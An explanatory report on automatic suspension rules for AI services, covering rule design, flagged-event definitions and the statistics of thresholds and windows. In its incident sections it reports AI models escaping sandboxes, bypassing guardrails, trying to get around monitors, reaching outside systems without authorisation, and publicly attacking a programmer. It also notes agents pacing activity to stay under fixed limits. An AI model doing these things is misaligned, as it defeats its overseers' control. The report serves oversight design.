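# Automatic suspension rules for deployed AI services and their gaming effects

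## What an automatic suspension rule is

An automatic suspension rule pauses a service when a measured quantity passes a preset limit, without waiting for a human decision. Stock exchanges, power grids and software systems all use such rules, usually called "circuit breakers" after the switch that cuts off an overloaded household circuit. For artificial intelligence, the rule is still mostly an idea. The operator, the company running an AI service, would keep a running count of signs that people were misusing the service or that it was misbehaving, and the service would go offline once the count passed the limit.

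The usual argument for an automatic suspension rule is speed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points to groups of AI systems that interact faster than people can supervise them, so nobody could step in while something was going wrong. A rule settled months before an incident also takes the decision away from a manager who would probably find reasons to wait, since the operator loses money for every hour its service is down.

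The drawback is that the rule reacts to a measured count or rate, which can change without a matching change in the harm it stands for. Gaming means changing the count or rate in this way. An outsider might push it up to get a service suspended, and an operator might hold it down to keep the service running.

### The parts of a rule

In an invented example, a company runs a chatbot, and a classifier (a smaller program that sorts text into categories) reads every request. If the classifier marks more than 500 requests in one hour as attempts to get help with biological weapons, the chatbot shuts off for all users. It stays off for at least six hours and does not restart until staff have read a sample of the marked requests.

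This rule counts flagged events, which are requests, outputs or actions that a classifier, a person or a report has marked as possible violations. Some of these events will come from students and novelists who are not breaking any rules. The threshold is 500 events, and the window, the period over which they are counted, is one hour. This is a count rule because it compares the number of flagged events with the threshold. A rate rule would compare the share of all use that is flagged, and might trip at one request in ten thousand.

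Scope is the part people most easily forget to specify. The invented rule stops the whole chatbot for all its users, but the same count could switch off one feature, or the service in one country. The last part is the reset, the condition under which the service may resume, which can be a timer, a test, a person's approval or a combination of these. "Automatic" applies only to the suspension, so a rule can suspend a service with no human involved and still need a human to bring it back. A false trip is a suspension that happens although the underlying danger has not risen, and it is very disruptive when the scope is wide and the reset is slow.

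Stock exchanges adopted trading halts after the crash of October 1987. In the United States today, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall stops it for the rest of the day.

### The software circuit breaker

Software engineers have the most exact version of an automatic suspension rule. For example, a program that sells airline tickets calls a separate program to take the payment. If the payment program is failing, thousands of repeated calls make the problem worse and tie up the ticket program's memory while it waits for answers. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern*, a guide for cloud developers, recommends routing the calls through a go-between that is always in one of three states.

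- **Closed.** Calls pass through as normal. (The word comes from wiring, where a closed circuit is the one that conducts.) Each failed call adds one to a failure counter, and the counter returns to zero at regular intervals, so occasional failures never pile up. If the failures within the period exceed the threshold, the breaker opens.
- **Open.** The breaker rejects every call immediately and starts a timer. Meanwhile somebody, or some other system, tries to fix the fault.
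- **Half-open.** When the timer runs out, the breaker lets a limited number of trial calls through. One failure among them reopens it and restarts the timer. After a set number of successes in a row it closes, and the failure counter goes back to zero.

The half-open state exists because a service that has just recovered may handle light traffic but fail again under heavy traffic. Engineers can adjust most other parts of the breaker. For example, the timer can start at a few seconds and increase to minutes if the fault persists, and the open state can return a stored answer instead of an error. Where recovery times vary a lot, Microsoft recommends a manual override that lets an administrator close the breaker early or force it open.

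Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025) describes a rate-based breaker. By default, it opens for 5 seconds if at least 10 percent of calls fail within a 30-second window, provided the window holds at least 100 calls. If a window holds only 99 calls and all of them fail, the breaker stays closed. The minimum is there because a percentage of very few calls is mostly noise. The guidance treats 10 percent as rather sensitive, and suggests starting at 50 percent or more if the people who run the called service haven't given a figure.

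The counter and the timer carry over to an AI service without much trouble, but the half-open test is less reliable. A few trial calls are informative for a broken payment program because it will generally fail them. Suppose instead that a rule suspends an AI service for suspected misuse, then reopens it to one user in a hundred. If nobody in that group sends a flagged request, the operator has learned very little, because the people who triggered the suspension may be among the other 99% of users or may be waiting.

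Scope is also a problem. Microsoft advises against using a circuit breaker on a service with a single critical entry point, since opening it could block all traffic, including requests that would have succeeded. It prefers separate breakers for separate hosts or functions, though it allows exceptions, such as when the called service is under heavy load and needs protection. A rule that suspends a whole chatbot is close to the case Microsoft warns about, because nearly everyone it cuts off was doing something harmless. An operator might still accept that if the rare harmful request were dangerous enough, but would have to justify the rule by the size of the harm rather than by the software precedent.

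### What the rule is not

Blocking a single request is the most common safeguard in AI services and the easiest to mistake for suspension. The model or a filter refuses one question but still accepts the next. China's national standard for generative AI, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), requires this kind of refusal for obviously extreme questions. A suspension rule depends almost entirely on memory of earlier requests, which a refusal doesn't need.

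Banning or suspending an account depends on a record of past behaviour, but only one person's. The best-documented example is also Chinese. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. According to the website Geopolitechs, providers were to cut off any user who entered unlawful or harmful material three times in a row or five times in one day. This is a count rule with a threshold and a time window, applied to each user separately. If a million people each send one bad request, it never triggers, whereas a service-wide count would have triggered long before the last request. But one person with a script could trigger a service-wide rule and suspend the service for everyone, while under a per-user rule that person would lose only an account.

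A shutdown that an official orders may look the same to users as an automatic suspension. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 model for all customers because of a government directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would similarly leave the order to the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). FindLaw, a legal information site, lists ten or more deaths and more than $100 million in damage among the bill's conditions, but reaching those figures would give officials the power to act and would not shut down a service automatically.

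Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it unclear who activates them and when doing so is justified. Whoever writes an automatic rule has to settle both questions before it can run, though they may settle them badly.

A company may also pause development, by stopping a model's training or delaying its release, because a test has found a dangerous ability. Such pauses rely on evidence from before the public has access. Amazon's safety framework commits the company to evaluating its most advanced models and their safeguards before deployment, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no mention in it of monitoring how well the safeguards work afterward. A suspension rule covers this later period, when the public is using the model.

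The term "circuit breakers" can cause confusion because AI researchers also use it for a training technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it heads towards harmful output. Zou and colleagues introduced the technique in 2024. Unlike an automatic suspension rule, it doesn't count anything or take a service offline.

### Circuit breakers for markets of AI agents

Five researchers at Google DeepMind make the clearest proposal to apply such rules to AI in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They worry that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task people routinely do, might emerge from a group of limited AI agents rather than from one powerful model. These agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would pass work to one another, so that the group could do what no member can. The researchers propose to let the agents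 trade inside a controlled market that can reach the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure only through monitored channels. Circuit breakers are one of ten measures they list for designing that market.

The breakers would monitor the market in real time for general indicators of risk and volatility, and for some more specific signs: a rapid rise in how often agents transact with each other, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, or a jump in the rate at which the network produces new tools. These signs measure speed and concentration, not flagged events in the sense of suspected violations. They are easier to measure than misuse because a machine can calculate them from logs with fairly little judgement. But they are also less direct evidence of harm, since a burst of transactions may just mean the agents have a lot of work.

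The response to a breach depends on the tier. At the lower end, the system automatically raises the cost of transactions or caps the number of requests it will accept from particular fast-moving agents or from one part of the market. At the upper end, it pauses all non-essential agent activity everywhere. A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full operation may resume once the anomaly has been classified and, if necessary, contained. Elsewhere in the paper, Tomašev and colleagues ask for safe ways to restart agents when the analysis finds that the interruption was unwarranted, so they do expect false trips.

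This specification is thin. The paper gives no thresholds or time windows, and it doesn't specify which activity counts as essential or how long the analysis may take. Some of this vagueness is deliberate, because the researchers expect advanced agents to keep their behaviour just below any fixed limit, for example by spacing out their transactions. They therefore want the exact trigger conditions to be hidden from participants and to change over time. That seems sensible against clever agents, but outsiders can't easily check whether an operator has followed a rule they aren't allowed to see. The researchers also concede in the conclusion that many of their measures still need to be developed in practice.

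Gruetzemacher limits breakers to accidental emergencies, where AI systems interact too fast or depend on each other too tightly. Cutting the connection ends the process, and operators can then investigate and restore service. In adversarial emergencies, an AI system works against the people trying to contain it and adapts, so he reserves slower measures for these. People authorise those measures and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

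His adversary is a machine, but the reasoning also seems to apply to human misusers. Stopping the service ends a runaway loop between agents, but people who want help with a weapon can return after the reset or try a different service in the meantime. If so, a suspension rule based on a service-wide count of misuse applies a tool for accidents to a largely adversarial problem, and it needs a better justification than the analogy with power grids and reactors.

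### Whether anyone uses one

No large general-purpose AI service is publicly known to have a rule that automatically suspends it for all users when flagged events reach a set number, and no known law requires such a rule. An operator could have one without disclosing it.

The closest Chinese rules are not automatic suspension rules for a whole service. The rule of three in a row or five in a day applied to individual users, and Geopolitechs reports that a later draft national standard made those numbers vague, asking providers only to set and publish their own rule. The final standard, in force since November 2025, covers a model's output as a whole and requires at least 90 percent of sampled content to be free of 31 listed risks. However, the clause that sets this threshold does not require an automatic pause when a model fails to meet it.

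In the United States, suspension rules have been proposed but not enacted. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November 2026 article in the trade publication Bureau of AI, reviewed three Californian and federal proposals on emergency shutdowns and found that they did not define their triggers.

Because there is no AI service to observe, most of the evidence on how people behave around a suspension threshold has to come from stock markets, money funds, workplace safety schemes and ordinary software, which have had such thresholds for years. Each differs from an AI service in ways that could change the result, including what it counts. An exchange can measure a fall in prices directly from its own trades, while an AI operator has to define a violation before it can count any.

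## What counts as a flagged event

An automatic suspension rule can react only to events that someone has defined and a system has recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so a suspension rule would have counted no events in that traffic, however low its threshold.

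Even when the logging works, flagged events are hard to define because a flag doesn't always mean that the operator suspects a violation. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, then added a new classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often. Both changes would raise the number of blocked requests even if users' behavior stayed the same. The operator would have to recalculate its threshold after every such adjustment or count something narrower.

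Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited use (such as writing ransomware), high-risk dual use (developing code that exploits a flaw), low-risk dual use (scanning public systems) and benign use (debugging). Its classifiers block many low-risk dual-use requests as well as those in the first two categories. A narrower rule could count only prohibited requests, but the classifier would have to tell the categories apart. The difference between a security test and an attack is often whether the target's owner agreed to it, which the text of a request may not reveal.

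Classifiers also miss some events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The figure covers production incidents in general, so the share for misuse could be quite different.

A rule can suspend the service after a single recorded event, count all events equally, weight them by severity, or group those with a common cause and evaluate each group as a whole.

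### Single events

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes machine-readable files that specify what an AI agent may do and what evidence it must log. Every card must list at least one "critical auto-fail" event, a single occurrence of which is enough to fail the agent. For an agent that makes bank payments, these events are sending money without an identity check on the customer, sending money to a sanctioned party, and overriding a control without two people's approval. For an agent that sorts patients by urgency, they are issuing a diagnosis, issuing a prescription, and assessing a patient without vital signs.

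A breach starts an immediate review or a "backout plan" (a procedure for reversing a change), which is close to automatic suspension but not quite the same. The banking card also has a detector for bursts of activity (more than three in an hour) and a 1 percent target for the share of payment attempts that break the policy over 30 days. A designer can therefore combine a single-event trigger with a count and a rate.

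The banking events suit a single-event trigger because a computer can look up whether an identity check took place. Deciding whether an AI service "gave serious help with a nerve agent" requires a judgement about content. On a service with hundreds of millions of requests a day, even a very accurate classifier will misjudge at least one of them.

Public health authorities accept some false alarms of this kind. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, apply the same idea to AI. They list events that call for immediate escalation, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and loss of control by the developer. They argue that acting before any confirmed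 harm makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and nobody can see both the dangerous act and its result. For example, a developer may see its model help with a weapon but never learn what the user did next.

That is a good argument for telling someone quickly, but a weaker one for shutting off every user. A mistaken suspension leaves everyone without the service, whereas some officials can deal with a mistaken report in an afternoon.

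### Plain counts

With a threshold above one, a single false flag no longer matters much, but someone has to decide whether to count runs or incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had reached real outside systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. A rule with a threshold of five would suspend the service if it counted runs, but not if it counted incidents.

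Counts can differ widely depending on whether the unit is an action or an incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic refers to the Mythos 5 part of that report as one incident. Neither usage is wrong. Sidhu and colleagues list two questions as open problems: whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people.

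### Weighting by severity

A plain count gives a request for ransomware the same weight as a student's careless question. Weighting would help if there were an agreed scale, and the most developed proposals grade jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model so that it bypasses its safeguards. Anthropic proposed one on June 30, 2026, as the US government lifted the order that had taken Fable 5 offline. That order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and officials had no common standard for how serious this was. The scale has four parts:

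- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily somebody can obtain the technique.

In an early draft of the full framework, Anthropic adds up the four scores to set a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

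The level also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today the same behavior is assigned a level of zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, made a similar proposal. The proposal grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*).

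These scales rate techniques, not individual requests. To use them in a suspension rule, the operator would have to match each flagged request to a rated technique, and a new technique has no rating until someone has studied it. Anthropic also intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, one critical event weighs as much as 125 low ones. The total then depends almost entirely on a few top ratings, and the weighted count starts to work like a single-event trigger.

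Who assigns the ratings matters too. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, so the finding that took the service offline would score low on capability gain. The company may well be right, but it has an obvious interest in a low rating. Outsiders have few ways to challenge such ratings. Most labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*.

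### Events with a common cause

Some harms are minor individually but severe in aggregate. Thousands of users, acting separately, used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while the millions of images together reach 4 or 5. A rule triggered only by severe single events would have missed all of them. A rule based on the number of violations would probably have caught them within the hour, if the operator had defined such images as violations and had a classifier that could recognise them.

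The researchers' own remedy is to group incidents with a shared root cause and assess the group. This is one of eight criteria in their framework, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does the law exclude this kind of incident, as it may for military uses?
3. Is the event on the list for immediate escalation?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents in a set period? If so, the assessor treats them as one.
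5. What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least level 4 out of 5?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems?

The assessor then escalates the incident for international coordination, sends an alert so that others can share information or help, or discards it. The researchers assessed ten incidents this way.

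| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok users mass-produce non-consensual images | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposes its database | Alert |
| Chatbot use contributes to psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
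| Military use of AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network seeds AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |

The framework handled sudden, severe incidents such as the espionage campaign well. Two other escalations, for the Grok images and the psychological harm, are less well supported. Both passed the severity test only after grouping, and even then neither reached level 4 in any category when the researchers applied a numerical scale. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to add scores across categories. A person can judge that these scores amount to severe harm overall, but an automatic rule would have needed a formula to do so.

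The sample is also small, the researchers designed the framework they were testing, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge the cases differently. They mainly looked for incidents that a framework would miss. They did not run it on thousands of ordinary, harmless events, so the test gives almost no information about false alarms, which matter far more for a suspension than for an alert.

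Psychological harm is also a problem because it has no clear start or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that suspended the service whenever such cases existed would keep it off permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously and react to an abnormal rise. This seems workable, though it accepts whatever level of harm existed when the company measured its baseline.

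The researchers trace these failures to three layers: the data that can be collected, the definitions that turn data into incidents, and the triggers that act on those incidents. A gap in one layer carries through to the next. Changing a trigger's threshold would not fix Anthropic's unlogged contractor chats, which were a gap in the data, or the missing formula for psychological harm, which is a gap in the definitions.

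### Reporting thresholds in law

Existing laws contain the most precise definitions of an AI incident, but meeting any of the thresholds below triggers a report, not a suspension. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers computer failures at financial firms, whether or not they involve AI.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
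| California's SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage); a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| DORA | Thresholds include more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, two or more EU countries, and losses above €100,000 | Not compared here |

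New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that lead frameworks like these to miss incidents. The most serious for a suspension rule is waiting for confirmed harm. In California, stolen weights become reportable only after someone has died or been injured, so a suspension triggered by the report would come after the harm. The clause on deceiving the developer is the main exception, and the closest thing in these laws to a flagged event.

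Some rules judge each incident alone. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together, whereas DORA makes firms combine incidents with the same root cause. Some legal terms also can't be tested in practice, since nobody can tell from a log entry that a company has infringed a fundamental right. SB 53's numerical thresholds can be tested, but a wide range of harm falls below them, including a breach that caused psychological harm to 10,000 users. Some rules also treat a continuous harm, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, as a series of separate events.

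DORA's numerical thresholds look like the best model for an automatic rule because a firm can measure most of them, but they may be harder to apply to AI services. An AI operator usually can't see what users do with an answer, whereas a bank can see on its own systems that its payments have stopped.

### The incidents of September 2026

*Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026), revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior by AI models. The models had bypassed guardrails, escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacked websites and tried to get around their monitors. Some incidents happened in the real world and others in internal tests, including tests designed to provoke such behavior. The total included failed attempts, and most incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies.

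A plain count of incidents would exceed almost any threshold here, partly because the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad behaviour produces many incidents. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of experiments, where escaping was the only way to solve the task. A company that ran twice as many of these tests would record about twice as many incidents. If a high count could suspend its service, the company would have a strong reason to test less.

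A suspension rule that excludes test runs can miss real intrusions, because a run labelled "test" can still affect outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

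Severity scores for jailbreaks don't help much either, because they measure how much a technique helps an attacker, and in these cases no user was an attacker. Grouping events by cause works better. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's agents hit a United Nations data hub more than 16,000 times between April and June. A rule could count those hits as 16,000 events or as one cluster, and one cluster seems closer to what went wrong. Anthropic's four intrusions could be grouped the same way, since they came from evaluations built by one partner.

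The problem is that clusters take time to find. Anthropic's first search, in July, missed one of the four intrusions because it overlooked a set of transcripts. The company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. An automatic rule based on the initial scan would have counted 9.2 million flagged events.

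A trigger based on the effects of a single event, such as an agent reaching a system outside the company without permission, would avoid much of this. It would apply equally to tests and real use, and it could act quickly. Parekh also relays a Fortune report that an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox on September 20. Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the training run. An automatic trigger could have removed most of that delay, but it would have stopped only the training run. Suspending the public service would have required a separate rule and evidence that the deployed model could do the same thing.

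## Counts, rates and time windows

Two operators can count the same flagged events and still suspend their services at different times if they apply different rules to the count. A hypothetical service, for example, handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, 10 of which are real misuse. Its classifier catches 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless sessions. The service goes offline as soon as a day's flags reach 1,100.

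### What a daily count measures

The harmless sessions produce about 1,000 false flags a day and the misuse adds 9, so the operator should expect about 1,009 flags a day, fewer than 1 percent of them correct. The share is this low even though the classifier isn't especially bad, because harmless sessions outnumber misuse by about 100,000 to one. At that ratio, even a small error rate on harmless sessions produces far more flags than the misuse does.

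The total varies from day to day. If flags arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the total follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of 1,009, or about 32. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015), a set of lecture slides on quality control, places the alarm limit for a count three standard deviations above the mean. Here that is 1,104, so 1,100 is a fairly conventional threshold. An ordinary day has about a 0.2 percent chance of reaching it, or about one false trip every 400 days.

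The rule is much worse at detecting misuse. Caught misuse has to rise about elevenfold, from 9 a day to 100, before the expected total reaches 1,100, and even then the service is suspended on only about half of days. If misuse doubles, the daily chance of a suspension rises from 0.2 to 0.6 percent. If one day of elevenfold misuse occurs each year, the rule has an even chance of catching it, but it also produces nearly one false suspension a year on average, so almost two thirds of all suspensions would be false.

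Real data would probably make this worse. JMP's statistical software manual, *Shewhart Control Charts for Attributes*, warns that the Poisson distribution often understates variation and so causes false alarms. On an AI service, one person may send forty versions of the same prompt, or a news story may lead thousands of people to ask about the same poison. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) notes that users also adapt to earlier answers, so their interactions aren't independent. If effects like these add a standard deviation of 50 flags to the Poisson variation, the chance of a false trip rises to about 6 percent a day, or roughly two suspensions a month.

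### Counts against rates

Now suppose traffic grows by 10 percent and the mix of users stays the same. The service handles 1,100,000 sessions, 11 of them misuse, and the average total rises to 1,110 flags. The count rule then suspends the service on about 62 percent of days, although no session is more likely to be dangerous than before. At 20 percent growth, it would suspend the service almost every day. A new school term or users arriving from a suspended rival could bring that much extra traffic.

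A rate rule avoids this. If the threshold is 0.11 percent of sessions, the larger service would need 1,210 flags to trip the rule, and its chance of a false trip stays at about 0.2 percent.

A count rule can catch increases in misuse that a rate rule misses. If traffic and misuse both triple, 30 people a day misuse the service instead of 10, but the rate stays the same. For help with weapons, the number of people may matter more than their share of traffic. Someone can also lower the rate by adding harmless traffic. But nearly all the flags in this example are false, and false flags increase with traffic, so a rising count mostly reflects a busier service. I think this is a strong reason to prefer the rate unless the classifier is far more precise than this one.

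Subtracting the expected false flags from the count should leave an estimate of the misuse itself. This estimate would average 9 per day, but its standard deviation would still be 32, so it would be negative on many days.

A rate rule does not protect against a change in the classifier. If an update makes the classifier flag 0.11 percent of harmless sessions instead of 0.1 percent, the average total becomes about 1,109 and both rules trip on roughly six days in ten.

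### Fixed and sliding windows

A fixed window resets its count to zero at a set time, such as midnight, while a sliding window always covers the most recent 24 hours. Suppose an attack adds 120 flags in the two hours around midnight. With a fixed window, 60 flags count toward each day, and both days end at about 1,069. A sliding window includes all 120 and reaches about 1,129, so the rule would probably trip.

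Sliding windows take little computing power to run. *CircuitBreaker*, the documentation for a widely used software library called Resilience4j, describes one window that covers a set number of recent calls and another that covers a set number of recent seconds. The second keeps a subtotal for each second and drops the oldest as a new one begins. An AI operator could cover a full day the same way with 1,440 one-minute subtotals.

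The disadvantage is that a sliding window causes more false trips at the same threshold. A fixed daily window produces one final total a day, while a sliding total rises and falls continuously and may cross the threshold at any moment. By a standard approximation, the invented service's chance of a false trip rises from 0.2 percent to about 2 percent a day, or one every seven weeks. Raising the threshold to about 1,125 would bring the chance back down. An operator that switches from a fixed to a sliding window without changing the threshold makes false trips about eight times as likely, perhaps without noticing.

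A shorter window also needs a threshold that is further above the average in percentage terms. With traffic spread evenly, the service averages 42 flags an hour. Dividing the daily threshold by 24 gives 46, which an ordinary hour has a 29 percent chance of reaching, so the rule would suspend the service several times a day. To keep false suspensions as rare as they are with the daily threshold, the hourly threshold has to be about 69, which is 64 percent above the average, compared with 9 percent for the daily threshold.

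An hourly rule is therefore good at catching bursts. Twenty-seven extra flags in an hour bring the expected total up to its threshold, and the suspension comes within the hour, whereas the daily rule would need 91. The daily rule is better at catching a steady rise in misuse, because 27 extra flags every hour amount to about 650 a day, and a much smaller rise could continue for a long time before triggering the hourly rule. An operator worried about both would have to run two windows and set each threshold higher to offset the additional false trips.

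### Minimum volumes

Rates are unreliable when traffic is light. If the operator applied its 0.11 percent limit to a small feature with 10,000 sessions a day, the limit would be 11 flags. The feature averages 10 flags a day, so it would shut down on about 43 percent of days.

Microsoft's guidance and Resilience4j both default to a minimum of 100 calls, which is enough when the alarm is set to trigger if half of all calls fail. It is far too few when the normal rate is one flag in a thousand sessions, because a single false flag among 100 sessions is 1 percent, nine times the limit. An AI service would need a minimum in the hundreds of thousands of sessions, and the rule would provide no protection below that number.

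The Iowa State slides have a better solution, which is to let the limit depend on the volume:

limit = λ + 3 × √(λ / k)

Here λ is the normal rate and k is the number of sessions. For a million sessions, the limit is 0.110 percent. For 10,000, it is 0.196 percent, or 20 flags instead of 11. The small feature is still partly protected, but its flags have to double to reach the limit.

### Cumulative sums

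All of these rules discard information, since a day with 1,090 flags has the same effect as a day with 950. Five days in a row at 1,070 would be strong evidence that something had changed, but the daily rule would do nothing. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up such small excesses:

S = max(0, S from the day before + x − μ − K)

Each day, the operator updates a running sum S to max(0, S + x − μ − K), where x is the number of flags that day, μ is the normal daily average and K is a small allowance for chance. The operator suspends the service when S exceeds a limit H. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents low counts in a quiet month from offsetting a later rise.

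*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, sets K at half the shift the operator wants to catch quickly and, in its main example, sets H at five standard deviations. For a rise of one standard deviation, or 32 flags a day, K is 16 and H is 159. A day then adds to the sum only if it has more than 1,025 flags. In the following run, caught misuse rises from 9 a day to about 59 on day 4.

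| Day | Flags | Flags minus 1,025 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,002 | −23 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,041 | +16 | 16 |
| 3 | 985 | −40 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,068 | +43 | 43 |
| 5 | 1,035 | +10 | 53 |
| 6 | 1,083 | +58 | 111 |
| 7 | 1,049 | +24 | 135 |
| 8 | 1,072 | +47 | 182 |

The sum passes 159 on day 8, the fifth day of the rise. No daily count has reached 1,100 by then, so the daily count rule would not have triggered yet.

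A CUSUM of raw counts is just as vulnerable to traffic growth as the daily rule. If traffic rose by 10 percent, the CUSUM would typically trip within two or three days. The operator can prevent this by replacing the fixed average with the number of flags expected from that day's traffic.

The textbook also describes a "head start" for processes that have just restarted, which would suit an AI service returning from a suspension. The sum starts at half of H instead of zero, so the rule trips again sooner if the original problem is still there. For a shift of one standard deviation, this cuts the average delay from 10.4 observations to 6.4. The average interval between false alarms falls only slightly, from 465 observations to 430.

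### False trips against delay

An operator can always get fewer false trips by accepting a longer wait for real ones. The table compares three daily thresholds and the CUSUM above, assuming Poisson variation and the same rise to 59 caught misuses a day.

| Rule | Average time between false trips | Average time to trip after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1,060 flags in a day | 18 days | 2 days |
| 1,100 flags in a day | 400 days | 9 days |
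| 1,140 flags in a day | about 100 years | 140 days |
| CUSUM (K = 16, H = 159) | about 900 days | 5 days |

The three thresholds differ by less than 8 percent, yet the first would close the service about twenty times a year and the last would let the misuse continue for more than four months. Results this sensitive to the threshold are also sensitive to small errors in the baseline. If the true average is 1,019 rather than 1,009, the chance of a false trip at the middle threshold more than doubles.

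CUSUM does better than the 1,100 rule on both measures, but it is slower than a single-threshold chart to detect a large jump. When the average jumps by five standard deviations, the textbook's single-threshold chart takes 1.02 observations on average to detect it, and its CUSUM takes 1.69. Quality engineers often run the two together for this reason. An AI operator probably should too, since a day's delay does the most harm during a sudden flood of dangerous requests.

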